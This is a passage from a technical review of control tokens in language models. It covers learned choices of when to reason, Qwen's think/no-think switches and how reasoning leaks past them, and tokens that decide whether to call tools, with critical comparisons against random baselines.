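The router did badly on AIME because it sent more than half of the questions to the model that gives brief answers. But on GSM8K it was more accurate than Thinkless and used less compute. A router can use a separate model that specialises in brief answers, while Thinkless needs one small model to be good at both brief answers and long reasoning.

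### What a 70% chance of [think] means

Fang and colleagues describe the learned choice as well calibrated. In the main text, they support this with examples and a histogram of the probability of [think] on MATH-500. Simple calculations got probabilities near 0, and questions with several conditions and concepts got probabilities near 1. This suggests that the token responds to difficulty, but it doesn't show calibration, because the histogram includes no outcomes to compare the probabilities with.

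It isn't clear which outcome the probability of [think] should match. Supervised fine-tuning ties a refusal token's probability to the frequency of refusals among similar prompts, but reinforcement learning has no such target. If the model writes [think] with probability p, its expected reward is p times the reward for reasoning plus (1 − p) times the reward for a short answer. This is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 unless the two rewards are equal. A probability of 0.7 may mean only that training hasn't yet moved p to 0 or 1, or that the penalty for drift is keeping it from getting there.

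In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the probability of a control token with the accuracy of the answers. In their models, the control token is the first line break after the reasoning block opens. A single break leads into reasoning, and a double break closes the block at once. The probability of the double break tended to rise with accuracy, but the relationship was weak and varied between datasets.

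### An empty reasoning block as the short token

A reasoning model already has a special token that ends its reasoning. If the model writes it immediately, the reasoning block is empty and the answer follows directly, so this token can replace [short] without adding to the vocabulary. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to choose whether to reason in this way, with no warm-up stage.

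The original model almost never ends its reasoning immediately, so ordinary sampling would produce no examples of this behavior to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the sampled answers to begin with the end-of-thinking token and the other half to begin with a typical opening word, such as "Alright". This also helps keep the model from collapsing into a single style, since every group contains both.

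Li and colleagues found that clipping causes a problem in their version of forced sampling. Clipping depends on the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled, which forced sampling fixes at 0.5. A token with a current probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 1.8, far outside a typical range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping often removes the training signal at the one position where the model decides whether to reason. They used a different rule at that position and kept ordinary clipping for the rest of the answer.

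*AdaptThink* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus δ for skipping the reasoning. The model learns to skip when the accuracy of its short answers is within δ of both the accuracy of its long answers and that of the original model. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses an empty block but gives a bonus only for correct answers. Short answers get the full bonus, while the bonus for long ones shrinks with length, especially on easy questions.

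These differences matter on hard questions. The table shows the accuracy a short answer must exceed under each reward. The value of g is illustrative, while 0.05 is the main setting of δ in both other papers. For *When2Think*, the long answer has the original model's typical length and accuracy.

| Accuracy with reasoning | Thinkless, g = 0.2 | *AdaptThink*, δ = 0.05 | *When2Think*, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
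| 90% | 81% | 85% | 87.6% |
| 30% | 27% | 25% | 29.7% |
| 0% | 0% | No minimum | 0% |

*AdaptThink* rewards the model for skipping reasoning even on questions it can't solve. That saves a lot of computation, but it also teaches the model to skip reasoning on questions that resemble those. The experiments are consistent with this. When δ was raised from 0 to 0.1, the share of AIME answers on which the 1.5B model skipped reasoning rose from 0.2% to 83.5%, and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%.

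### The same model with different baselines

Zhang and colleagues started from the same 1.5B model as Fang and colleagues. At δ = 0.05, their version scored 82.0% on MATH-500, used 1,782 tokens per answer, and skipped reasoning 77% of the time. They report this score as a gain of 1.4 points, whereas Thinkless scored 81.8%, a loss of more than four points.

The contrast comes from the baselines. The original model scored 80.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 86.1% in Fang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens, which probably caused some of the original model's long answers to fail. A method that shortens answers gains accuracy under such a limit even if it doesn't improve the reasoning.

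They also checked whether their models had started to reason inside the direct answers, by searching for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These appeared in 7.9% of the 1.5B model's direct answers, about the same as before training. For a 7B model, the rate rose from 0.9% to 4.2% after training. Both rates are low, so the empty block mostly kept reasoning out of the direct answers.

Shim and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model again. On MATH-500, their version used reasoning on roughly 20% of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, with 28% fewer tokens. Choosing between styles did not contribute to this improvement, since the model used reasoning on every AIME problem. A version trained without the short style did about as well, at 57.3%.

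Their re-test of Thinkless produced very different results from the original paper. On GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by changing numbers or adding distractions, Thinkless chose the short style for only 14.7% of answers, compared with 87% on GSM8K in Fang and colleagues' tests. On a set of olympiad problems, its few short-style answers averaged 9,785 tokens, more than its long-style answers.

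The altered problems may account for part of the change. The prompt may also have contributed, because Shim and colleagues told every model to give a step-by-step solution, which might well encourage [think]. If so, the learned choice depends on the prompt's wording as well as the question's difficulty.

The learned choice of when to reason also transfers poorly to other subjects. The *When2Think* model learned only from mathematics problems. On a broader test, it reasoned on about 64% of easy mathematics questions but 97% of easy questions in other subjects, including all of those in law and history. Zhang and colleagues' models skipped reasoning on only about 16% of MMLU questions.

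### Does the choice beat a coin flip?

A model that reasons about half of its questions will usually score between always reasoning and never reasoning, even if it picks the questions at random. We can conclude that a control token classifies questions well only if the model scores higher than it would by reasoning about the same share of questions chosen at random. The published results for Thinkless don't allow this comparison because they don't include tests with each token forced after reinforcement learning.

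Kim and colleagues' results do allow it. They used a warm-up like the one in Thinkless, then applied reinforcement learning to the control token alone. The model still wrote full answers so that a program could mark them, but the rest of each answer had no direct effect on the update. They estimate that this needs about 2% of *AdaptThink*'s training computation. The training also left the two styles almost unchanged. For Qwen3 8B, average accuracy on three mathematics tests with reasoning forced was 78.6% before any training and 77.3% after it. With short answers forced, it went from 43.4% to 42.6%.

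The last column below shows the score expected from choosing between think and short at random with the same think rate, calculated from the original model's scores in each style.

| Test | Stage | Think rate | Accuracy | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Warm-up | 53.5% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH-500 | Token trained | 25.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2024 | Warm-up | 59.2% | 54.0% | 54.4% |
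| AIME 2024 | Token trained | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Warm-up | 59.2% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Token trained | 53.1% | 42.5% | 44.2% |

After the warm-up, the model's choice of when to reason was no better than chance, as expected from training on equal numbers of long and short answers. Reinforcement learning improved the choice on MATH-500, where the model beat random choice by more than three points while reasoning on only a quarter of the problems. On the two AIME tests, it still did no better than chance.

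*ADaPT* shows a similar pattern in a 7B model. The average lengths it reports can be used to calculate the score of a random mixture that uses the same number of tokens. The learned choice beat this mixture by about four points on GSM8K (90.8% against 86.7%) and MATH-500 (76.8% against 72.9%). On olympiad problems, it scored 35.8%, slightly below the mixture's 36.2%.

The token seems to separate out the easy questions in a mixed set but ranks hard ones poorly. That is plausible, because the model has to choose before it starts solving the problem, and two competition problems of similar length can look equally hard until someone tries them.

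This also limits what a threshold can do. Li and colleagues found that moving the threshold on the think token changed accuracy and length smoothly, so one trained model could serve developers with different budgets. But at a setting where Kim and colleagues' model reasoned on 38% of questions, its average accuracy was 60.8%, five points better than when the questions to reason on were chosen at random. When it reasoned on 60% of questions, accuracy was 63.0%, about the same as with random choice and far below the 77.3% it reached when it always reasoned.

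## Think and no-think switches chosen by the user

Thinkless and similar methods train a model to choose when to reason. With a hybrid model, the user makes that choice, using a tag or setting to have the same model reason at length or answer directly. This switch steers the model but doesn't classify anything, so its usefulness depends on how reliably it steers.

### Two ways to set the switch

Cho (2025) describes two switches in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were released in April 2025. One is a tag, /think or /no_think, that the user types into a message. It works like CTRL's control codes. Cho suggests that the Qwen team trained the models to follow the tag by attaching /think to examples with reasoning and /no_think to examples without.

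The other is a parameter called enable_thinking, which acts through the chat template, the script that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. BestHub's *How Qwen3 Controls Hybrid Reasoning with the enable_thinking Parameter* reproduces the relevant lines of the template. If a developer sets the parameter to false, the template begins the model's reply with an empty reasoning block (an opening marker, a blank line and a closing marker), and the model continues with the answer. If the parameter is true, these lines add nothing, and the model opens the block itself.

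*AdaptThink* used the same empty block but let the model choose whether to close it immediately. Inserting the empty block before generation guarantees that the model skips reasoning there, but it can still reason in its answer.

### How much reasoning leaks into the answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this leakage in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. In one example, Qwen3 8B left the think block empty on an AIME geometry problem, then interrupted its answer to write that a step was wrong. Its final answer was 51, while in think mode it gave the correct answer, 113.

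They measured leakage by counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in all the responses. They also compared Qwen3 8B with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an older model with no think mode. The last column shows their totals divided by the number of responses, which appears to be ten per question.

| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
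| MATH-500 | Qwen3, think | 92.8% | 4,384 | 16.7 |
| | Qwen3, no-think | 82.9% | 958 | 0.13 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3, think | 63.3% | 11,395 | 40.6 |
| | Qwen3, no-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 0.61 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Qwen3, think | 59.1% | 7,451 | 33.4 |
| | Qwen3, no-think | 47.9% | 1,365 | 0.31 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

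The switch works. It cut the length by 64% on AIME and by about 80% on the other two tests, and it removed around 99% of the reflection words. By this count, little reflection remains, with roughly one such word in every eight MATH-500 answers.

Counting reflection words misses reasoning that contains no second thoughts, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers. It found reasoning outside the block in 92% to 100% of no-think answers from three Qwen3 models. But the 8B model's MATH-500 answers, at least 500 in total, contained only 113 reflection words in that test, so most of the answers the judge flagged had none. The judge presumably flagged them for their worked steps, which are normal in answers to mathematics problems. The prompt in the geometry example asked the model to reason step by step.

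Qwen2.5 is also an imperfect baseline. It belongs to an earlier generation, so its shorter and less accurate answers may have little to do with lacking a think mode. Its reported MATH-500 score also varies from 60% to 75% across the paper.

Another experiment compared three versions of the same 7B base model, trained on reasoning examples only, direct answers only, or a mixture of both (the hybrid). In think mode, the hybrid did about as well on MATH-500 as the pure reasoning model (86.1% against 86.7%). In no-think mode, it used 2,971 tokens and about 13 reflection words per answer, while the model trained only on direct answers used 430 tokens and no reflection words. The hybrid also scored higher (77.4% against 53.1%), so the leaked reasoning probably helped. This is stronger evidence of leakage than the Qwen3 results, although the model was trained much less thoroughly.

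### Training choices that reduce leakage

Wang and colleagues then varied how they trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, using mathematics problems with long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and short solutions from another dataset. The table gives no-think accuracy and tokens per answer on MATH-500.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 60.1%, 2,214 tokens | 63.9%, 776 tokens |
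| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | 62.1%, 1,438 tokens | 61.8%, 943 tokens |
| Two no-think examples for every think example (80,000 examples) | 63.2%, 1,086 tokens | 66.8%, 761 tokens |
| Reasoning examples first, then a mixture (80,000 examples) | 63.2%, 1,086 tokens | 51.9%, 640 tokens |
| Reasoning examples first, then a mixture (140,000 examples) | 63.9%, 776 tokens | 63.6%, 586 tokens |

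All of these changes shortened the answers, but some also lowered accuracy. Training in two phases reduced no-think accuracy by more than ten points at 80,000 examples, and the drop disappeared only at 140,000. Raising the share of no-think examples from about half to two-thirds lowered think-mode accuracy on AIME from 27.7% to 25.0%. Using different questions for the two modes made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B.

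The switch also transferred poorly to other subjects. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 140,000 mathematics examples shortened no-think answers by 65% on MATH-500 but by only 17% on GPQA, where they were still about 4,600 tokens long.

Their final recipe combines 140,000 examples with two-phase training. Compared with training on 80,000 mixed examples, it reduced no-think answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. The extra data account for about 310 of the 500 tokens saved. The reflection-word count is not very stable, since a second evaluation of the recipe gave 1,535 with almost the same answer length.

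On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, the same recipe halved the length of no-think answers but lowered their accuracy from 81.0% to 60.6%. Much of the original accuracy apparently depended on the leakage. A developer who wants short answers at a predictable cost might accept the loss, but many users would prefer the leaky version. Shorter answers with fewer reflection words therefore don't by themselves show that a no-think mode has improved.

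### *Mid-Think*: the words behind the switch

The same research group published two responses in 2026. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues asked which part of the text triggers each mode. In Qwen3 8B's think mode, later tokens attended most to the word "Okay", which the model usually begins its reasoning with. In no-think mode, they attended most to the blank line after the closing marker.

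Attention alone doesn't show that a token causes a behaviour, so Yang and colleagues also changed how the reply began:

| Start of the reply | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasoning block | 83.2% | 21.3% |
| Normal reasoning block, opening with "Okay" | 94.6% | 71.6% |
| "Okay" with no reasoning markers | 94.1% | 72.7% |
| An invented "reason" tag, then "Okay" | 94.0% | 72.7% |
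| Empty reasoning block, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% |

The ordinary word "Okay" was enough to start the full reasoning mode without a reserved marker. The marker may matter mainly because it makes "Okay" the likely next word.

The trigger seems to come from the training data. Another model, trained on reasoning that began with "We need", responded to "We" instead. Qwen3 8B behaved almost as in ordinary no-think mode when Yang and colleagues put "We" after an empty block.

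Mid-Think deliberately combines the conflicting signals. It starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, followed by a new tag and "Okay", which produces a medium amount of reasoning without any training. Yang and colleagues compared it on Qwen3 14B with two other training-free methods: stopping the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, and prompting the model to reason more briefly.

| Method on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Tokens |
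|---|---|---|
| No-think | 86.3% | 899 |
| Mid-Think | 92.1% | 2,589 |
| Reasoning limited to 2,000 tokens | 89.6% | 2,673 |
| Reasoning limited to 5,000 tokens | 92.2% | 4,136 |
| Prompt asking for shorter reasoning | 91.2% | 3,131 |
| Think | 94.4% | 4,904 |

Mid-Think matched the accuracy of the 5,000-token limit with 37% fewer tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the model's reasoning on hard problems, whereas Mid-Think lets the model finish. The trade-off was worse for programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, Qwen3 8B scored 40.8% in no-think mode, 49.7% with Mid-Think and 65.9% in think mode.

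The method offers only one intermediate level, and the developer has to find the right trigger for each model. A token limit is cruder but can take any value.

Yang and colleagues also used the Mid-Think format during reinforcement learning. Qwen3 8B scored 71.6% on AIME before this training, 69.8% after training without Mid-Think, and 72.4% after training with it. The abstract reports the difference between the two trained models as an improvement, but most of it is a small decline that Mid-Think avoided. Mid-Think also cut training time from 54 to 46 hours.

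As a side effect, reinforcement learning in no-think mode taught Qwen3 8B to reason after the empty think block, because the correct answers that earned rewards often required reasoning. Its no-think accuracy on AIME rose from 21.3% to 62.9%, and its answers grew from about 4,500 to 13,600 tokens. Training in the other two modes also lengthened no-think answers on AIME, to more than 7,000 tokens. Developers who add reinforcement learning to a hybrid model should therefore retest the off switch.

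### *Path-Lock Expert*: separate parameters for each mode

If the two modes interfere because they share parameters, separating the parameters should help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Path-Lock Expert*. They gave each transformer layer two copies of its feed-forward network, the part that processes every position separately, with one copy for each mode. The two modes shared the rest of the model.

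A program finds the last /think or /no_think tag in the prompt and uses the matching copies for the whole reply. During training, each example updates only the shared parts and the copies for its own mode. The model needs about 1.67 times as much storage but no more computation per token, because only one copy runs.

In an ordinary hybrid model, the control token is part of the context, and the network can give it more or less weight. In *Path-Lock Expert*, a program uses the token to select the parameters, so the rest of the prompt can't change that selection. The shared attention layers can still carry reasoning behavior into the no-think answer.

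The main experiment started from Qwen3 4B Instruct, a later model that Qwen released without a think mode. The table compares this model with the no-think modes of two hybrids trained from it. Each cell gives accuracy, tokens per answer and reflection words per answer.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary hybrid | Path-Lock Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 9,932, 2.06 | 35.3%, 8,665, 6.01 | 44.7%, 4,101, 0.35 |
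| MATH-500 | 94.5%, 1,813, 0.36 | 83.3%, 1,040, 0.15 | 82.4%, 702, 0.05 |
| GPQA | 42.3%, 445, 0.14 | 46.0%, 2,514, 5.34 | 45.9%, 736, 0.23 |

Compared with the ordinary hybrid, Path-Lock Expert gave much shorter answers with far less leakage. Its accuracy was higher on AIME and about the same on the other two tests. In think mode, the two scored about the same on AIME (61.3% and 60.0%).

On AIME, however, both of Path-Lock Expert's modes scored lower than the original model, which lacks a think mode. The no-think mode was nearly 19 points less accurate but used 59% fewer tokens, and the think mode was two points less accurate.

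The gains look even larger on a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, where no-think accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.2%, against 63.6% for the ordinary hybrid. According to the paper, the baselines used identical training data, but this baseline's scores match those of the recipe in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, which used a different dataset. The direct answers in the new dataset came from a much larger Qwen model and were filtered to keep only correct ones without reflection words, so better data could explain much of the gain.

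Another experiment suggests the training data matter a great deal. When the researchers trained Path-Lock Expert from Qwen3 4B Instruct on the older dataset, its no-think accuracy on AIME was 14.0% instead of 44.7%. Separate parameters seem to help keep the two modes separate, but they don't determine how good the direct answers are.

### Why Qwen split its hybrid model

Qwen's documentation presents switching within a single model as a main feature of the April 2025 release. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reports that on 21 July, after discussions with users, Alibaba announced it would instead train separate instruct and thinking models to get the best quality. The statement it quotes doesn't mention leakage.

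Willison noted that the instruct model dropped the /no_think tag because it had no reasoning mode to turn off. According to Qwen's model card, its counterpart supports only thinking mode. A similar pair of smaller models followed at the end of the month. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) called the split a reversal of the April approach.

The published experiments neither confirm nor refute Alibaba's reason. Mixing the two kinds of data hardly affected think mode in Wang and colleagues' 7B model, but that experiment was small and used only supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B Instruct, a "non-thinking" model, could still write long answers. It used almost 10,000 tokens per answer on AIME but only 445 on GPQA. It had no separate reasoning block, but it still worked through hard mathematics in its answers and varied their length without a switch.

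### The return to one model, and effort levels

Qwen later put both modes back into one model. According to its model card, Qwen3.5 4B reasons by default, answers directly if the developer sets enable_thinking to false, and doesn't officially support the old typed tags. The default can differ within a family. The 2B version doesn't reason unless the developer turns reasoning on, according to DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-2B*.

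In the 4B card, Qwen recommends separate sampling settings for "reasoning tasks" in non-thinking mode, so it evidently expects people to use that mode for problems that need some working. This is another reason not to treat every worked step in an answer as a failure of the switch.

Qwen3.6 kept the on-off switch. A hosting company's page, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (bulk-llm-runs.pages.dev), says that reasoning is on by default and that the model has no effort setting. Alibaba added one in Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights it released in December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that developers can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off.

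Other developers had already offered more than two settings. Wang and colleagues credit Google's Gemini with popularising hybrid reasoning in 2025 through an adjustable thinking budget, and they say OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models offer different depths of reasoning. They also classify DeepSeek V3.1 as a hybrid model.

A developer could implement a budget or an effort level with a reserved control token, an instruction in the prompt or a program that stops the reasoning at a limit. A program can enforce a token limit exactly, but a control token or an instruction works only as well as the model has learned to follow it.

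## Function tokens: deciding whether to call a tool and which one

Users set a think switch, but a model that can use tools usually has to decide when to use them. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or the function that turns on a phone's torch. The model writes a call that names the tool and gives its arguments (the values the tool needs). Another program runs the call and usually adds the result to the context.

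A model with access to tools has to decide whether to call one and, if so, which. Developers have tried special tokens for both decisions. Many current models have a special token for whether to call a tool, but most seem to write the tool's name as ordinary text.

### A token that requests a search

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to decide when to look something up. Before each stretch of text, usually a sentence, the model predicts a retrieval token with one of three values: yes, no, or continue with the passages it already has. If the value is yes, a program fetches passages, mostly from Wikipedia.

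Asai and colleagues got the labels from GPT-4 by showing it an instruction with a finished reply and asking whether web documents would help produce a better response. They used about 12,600 of these judgements to train a smaller critic model, which agreed with GPT-4 on 93.8% of test cases. The critic then inserted tokens into about 146,000 training examples. The final model learned to predict these tokens along with the text, but not the retrieved passages, which were left out of the loss.

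These labels depend more on the question than on the model. A question about a capital city can get a "yes" even if the model can already answer it, and the 7B and 13B models were trained on the same labels. The [IDK] token, by contrast, is trained on a model's own mistakes. The critic also had access to the finished reply, whereas the final model has to predict the token before writing the reply.

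A developer can replace the model's own choice with a threshold δ. The program searches when

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.24, "no" 0.56 and "continue" 0.20. Greedy decoding picks "no", but the program searches because "yes" has 0.3 of the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is above the default threshold of 0.2. As with a refusal token, the developer can change how often this happens by moving the threshold, without retraining. When Asai and colleagues raised the threshold and the model searched less, accuracy fell more on PopQA's questions about obscure subjects than on a test of health claims.

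They chose a threshold of 0.2 to encourage frequent searching, and used 0 on a test that required citations. The main results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model decides when to search. As with think tokens, the informative comparison would be with a model that searches equally often but on randomly chosen questions.

### Ranking answers with more tokens

After a search, the model writes a separate candidate sentence for each passage. It also predicts three more tokens, which rate whether the passage is relevant, how far it supports the sentence, and how useful the reply is. Asai and colleagues call all four kinds reflection tokens. The program scores each candidate as

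p(sentence) + s_relevant + s_supported + 0.5 × s_useful

Here s_relevant is the probability of "relevant" rather than "irrelevant", and s_supported is the probability of full support plus half the probability of partial support. The usefulness score is the probability-weighted average of the five possible ratings, which are scaled from −1 to 1.

| | Sentence from passage A | Sentence from passage B |
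|---|---|---|
| p(sentence) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Relevant | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Supported | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35 | 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.80 |
| Useful, halved | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.05 | 2.20 |

In this invented example, B scores higher overall because its passage supports it better, although the model gave A's wording a higher probability. A developer who cares most about evidence can increase the weight on support. In Asai and colleagues' tests, a higher weight made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

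Like the confidence tokens used for routing, the support and usefulness tokens judge text the model has already written. They affect the reply because the program uses their probabilities to choose between candidates.

The fairest comparison is with a model that was trained on the same instructions and replies without the tokens and was given search results at test time. The 7B Self-RAG model scored 54.9% on PopQA against that model's 48.7%, and 72.4% against 64.3% on the health claims. On long answers, its citation precision was 66.9% against 5.0%, but its answers contained slightly fewer of the expected facts (30.0% against 31.0%). PopQA accuracy dropped sharply when the program always used only the top search result, so much of the benefit probably came from choosing between passages rather than deciding when to search.

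### A decision token before every reply

Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*, tried a single token for all tools. Their model starts every reply with either [answer] or [use tool], then writes the answer or the call. They fine-tuned Breeze-7B, a model for English and Traditional Chinese, on 110,000 ordinary instructions and 110,000 examples of function calls.

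None of the available functions was relevant to the test questions, so any call was needless. The table shows the rate of needless calls for two prompt formats, one that lists the functions in a dedicated section and one that lists them in the system prompt.

| Training | Dedicated section | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No decision token | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Decision token | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Decision token and 1,000 no-call examples | 42.5% | 34.6% |

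There is no good evidence that the token alone helps. It made needless calls more common in one format and less common in the other. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/240, so the test apparently had 240 questions, which would make the increase 29 questions and the decrease 19.

Adding the no-call examples reduced needless calls in both formats. To make each example, Chen and colleagues took one with several functions and deleted the function that the original reply had called. The correct output is then just [answer]. The rest of the reply doesn't have to be written, because the model learns how to continue after [answer] from the ordinary instructions. The method assumes none of the remaining functions could do the job, which will sometimes be wrong.

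This resembles the result for refusal tokens, where contrast data reduced false refusals more than the token did. But Chen and colleagues did not test the no-call examples without the token, so it isn't clear whether the token did more than make the examples easy to produce. The gain also came with a small drop in accuracy on questions that did need a call, from 85.3% to 84.8% in one format and from 85.9% to 83.4% in the other.

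Two tokens also miss some useful distinctions. If a user asks for a flight without giving a date, the model should neither call the booking tool nor answer as if it had. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested whether models could also ask a follow-up question or admit that the tools couldn't help. Leading tool-calling models at the time had considerable room for improvement. Training on preferences between responses helped more than ordinary fine-tuning.

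### Call delimiters do the same job

Many models already mark the beginning of a tool call with a special token, so that a program can find the call in the text. This token can also serve as a decision token. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses it this way to study Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned off, where a reply starts with either this token or ordinary text.

A developer can read the decision from the delimiter's probability, without an extra [answer] token. If the delimiter has a probability of 0.3 at the first position, the probability of not calling a tool there is 0.7, however many different words could begin an answer. The developer can put a threshold on the delimiter's probability, as with a refusal token. If the model reasons first, the decision comes later and can't be read from the first token.

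The same work found that changing one verb could reverse the decision. With the same tool available, asking the model to "write" a function often produced a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function could produce a text reply. This difference may be reasonable, since the first request asks for code and the second for an explanation. But a threshold tested on one style of request may not work for another.

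### VoiceChat: training the model not to call

When a text model doesn't call a tool, it writes something else instead. The speech model in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat*, which NVIDIA released in September 2026, has a separate output channel for tool calls. The model listens and speaks at the same time, and every 80 milliseconds it predicts one token for its reply and another for the function channel. It fills the function channel with padding until it needs to call a tool, then writes a start-of-call token, the call and an end-of-call token. The program then adds the tool's result, which doesn't count toward the training loss.

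Unlike ordinary padding, this padding counts towards the loss, so the model gets explicit training in not calling tools. The first stage of training contained no tool calls but still taught the model to predict padding on the function channel. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* describes this training as important for preventing needless calls, but its main experiments don't include a model trained without it.

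A two-minute conversation has 1,500 of these decisions, and a call might start at only one of them. To keep the padding from dominating, NVIDIA gave it a weight of 0.3 in the loss, compared with 6 for the start-of-call token. This changes what the token's probability means. Suppose a call should start in a share f of similar moments, and only these two tokens matter. The probability p that minimises the weighted loss satisfies

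p / (1 − p) = (6 / 0.3) × f / (1 − f) = 20 f / (1 − f)

If a call is right in 1% of such moments, the model should learn a probability of about 17%. The weights have the same effect as a logit bias of ln 20, or about 3, so a developer would need to correct for them before treating the model's probability as the chance that a call is right.

On a test with recorded human speech, the model chose tools slightly better than two versions of Google's Gemini Live but was much worse at filling in the arguments. To pass, a model must call exactly the right tools with perfect arguments.

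| Model | Tool selection (F1) | Argument accuracy | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceChat | 82.5% | 42.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 78.6% | 59.3% | 49.0% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 81.7% | 58.8% | 54.0% |

NVIDIA warns that VoiceChat may still skip calls or answer from its own knowledge when it should use a tool, and recommends no more than five tools per session.

### ToolkenGPT: one token for each tool

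The tokens described so far indicate that a call is due, but something else determines which tool to call. *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead gives every tool its own token, called a toolken. It adds one row per tool to the output matrix of a LLaMA model and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

Tools and words then compete in a single softmax. Suppose the text so far is "A square field has sides of 16 feet, so its area is", and only two words and two tools matter:

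| Next token | Logit | Probability without tools | Probability with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2", the first digit of 256 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| "about" | 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| [square] | 5 | | 0.64 |
| [multiply] | 3 | | 0.09 |

The probability of calling some tool is 0.64 + 0.09, or 0.73. Given a call, the probability of [square] is 0.64/0.73, or 0.88. Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so a developer can read the decision to call a tool separately from the choice of tool.

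If the model picks [square], the program switches it to writing arguments:

1. The program pauses the answer and builds a new prompt from examples of calls to the square function and the text so far.
2. The model completes the call by writing the argument, 16.
3. The calculator returns 256, and the program adds this number to the answer.
4. The model returns to its normal prompt and continues with "square feet".

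Hao and colleagues trained on ordinary text such as "the area is 256 square feet", but replaced the target at the digit 2 with [square] and masked the loss on the 5 and 6. The other targets were still the original words, so training also kept the tool tokens' logits low where no call was needed.

The real digits stayed in the context, and the toolken never appeared there. The toolken has an output row but no input row, so it only classifies. The program steers the model by changing the prompt. Because the model was frozen, each new row works much like a linear probe.

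When several tools are suitable, the probability of a call can split between them, just as the probability of a refusal can split between refusal categories. Adding up the tools' probabilities before deciding whether to call one would correct for this.

### What the learned tokens achieved in 2023

Hao and colleagues compared ToolkenGPT with the same models using tools described in the prompt:

| Test | Tools | Described in the prompt | ToolkenGPT |
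|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with large numbers | 4 | 32% | 33% |
| One-step calculations | 13 | 57% | 73% |
| Calculations with several steps | 13 | 6% | 15% |
| Plans for a simulated household | 58 | 20% | 68% |

The advantage appeared only with more than four tools. The prompt could not then demonstrate each one, because it included only four worked examples, which covered five of the 13 mathematical tools. Some of ToolkenGPT's advantage could also have come from its special prompt for arguments, so Hao and colleagues gave the prompted model that too. This raised that model's score on one-step calculations only from 57% to 60%, so most of ToolkenGPT's advantage must have come from choosing tools better.

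In the household test, each action and each object had a token. When told to sit at a desk, the prompted models produced a command to sit on the desk, which the simulator doesn't allow, while ToolkenGPT had learned from its training examples to choose the chair. A better prompting method, which favours valid actions while the model generates, reached 38%, 30 points below ToolkenGPT. The test had only 50 tasks, but that gap is too large to be noise.

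Learning the 13 mathematical tokens took a 7B model two minutes on one consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, took 40 minutes on eight data-centre processors and was somewhat more accurate on one-step calculations (62% against 55%). Good training examples mattered more than computing time. On a test with 30 database lookups, accuracy was 95% with 40 real examples per tool and 52% with 40 synthetic ones.

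### Octopus v2: a phone assistant with its functions built in

*Octopus v2* (2024) extended the idea by fine-tuning all of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to use 20 Android functions. Each function has a numbered token. To call a function, the model writes its token, then the arguments and an end token. Unlike a toolken, the function token stays in the context, so it both selects the function and conditions the arguments that follow.

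The training data included the functions' descriptions, so the prompt doesn't have to. According to *Octopus v2*, this shortens the context by 95%. The published results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per call |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus, 1,000 examples per function | 99.5% | 0.38 s |
| Octopus, 100 examples per function | 98.1% | |
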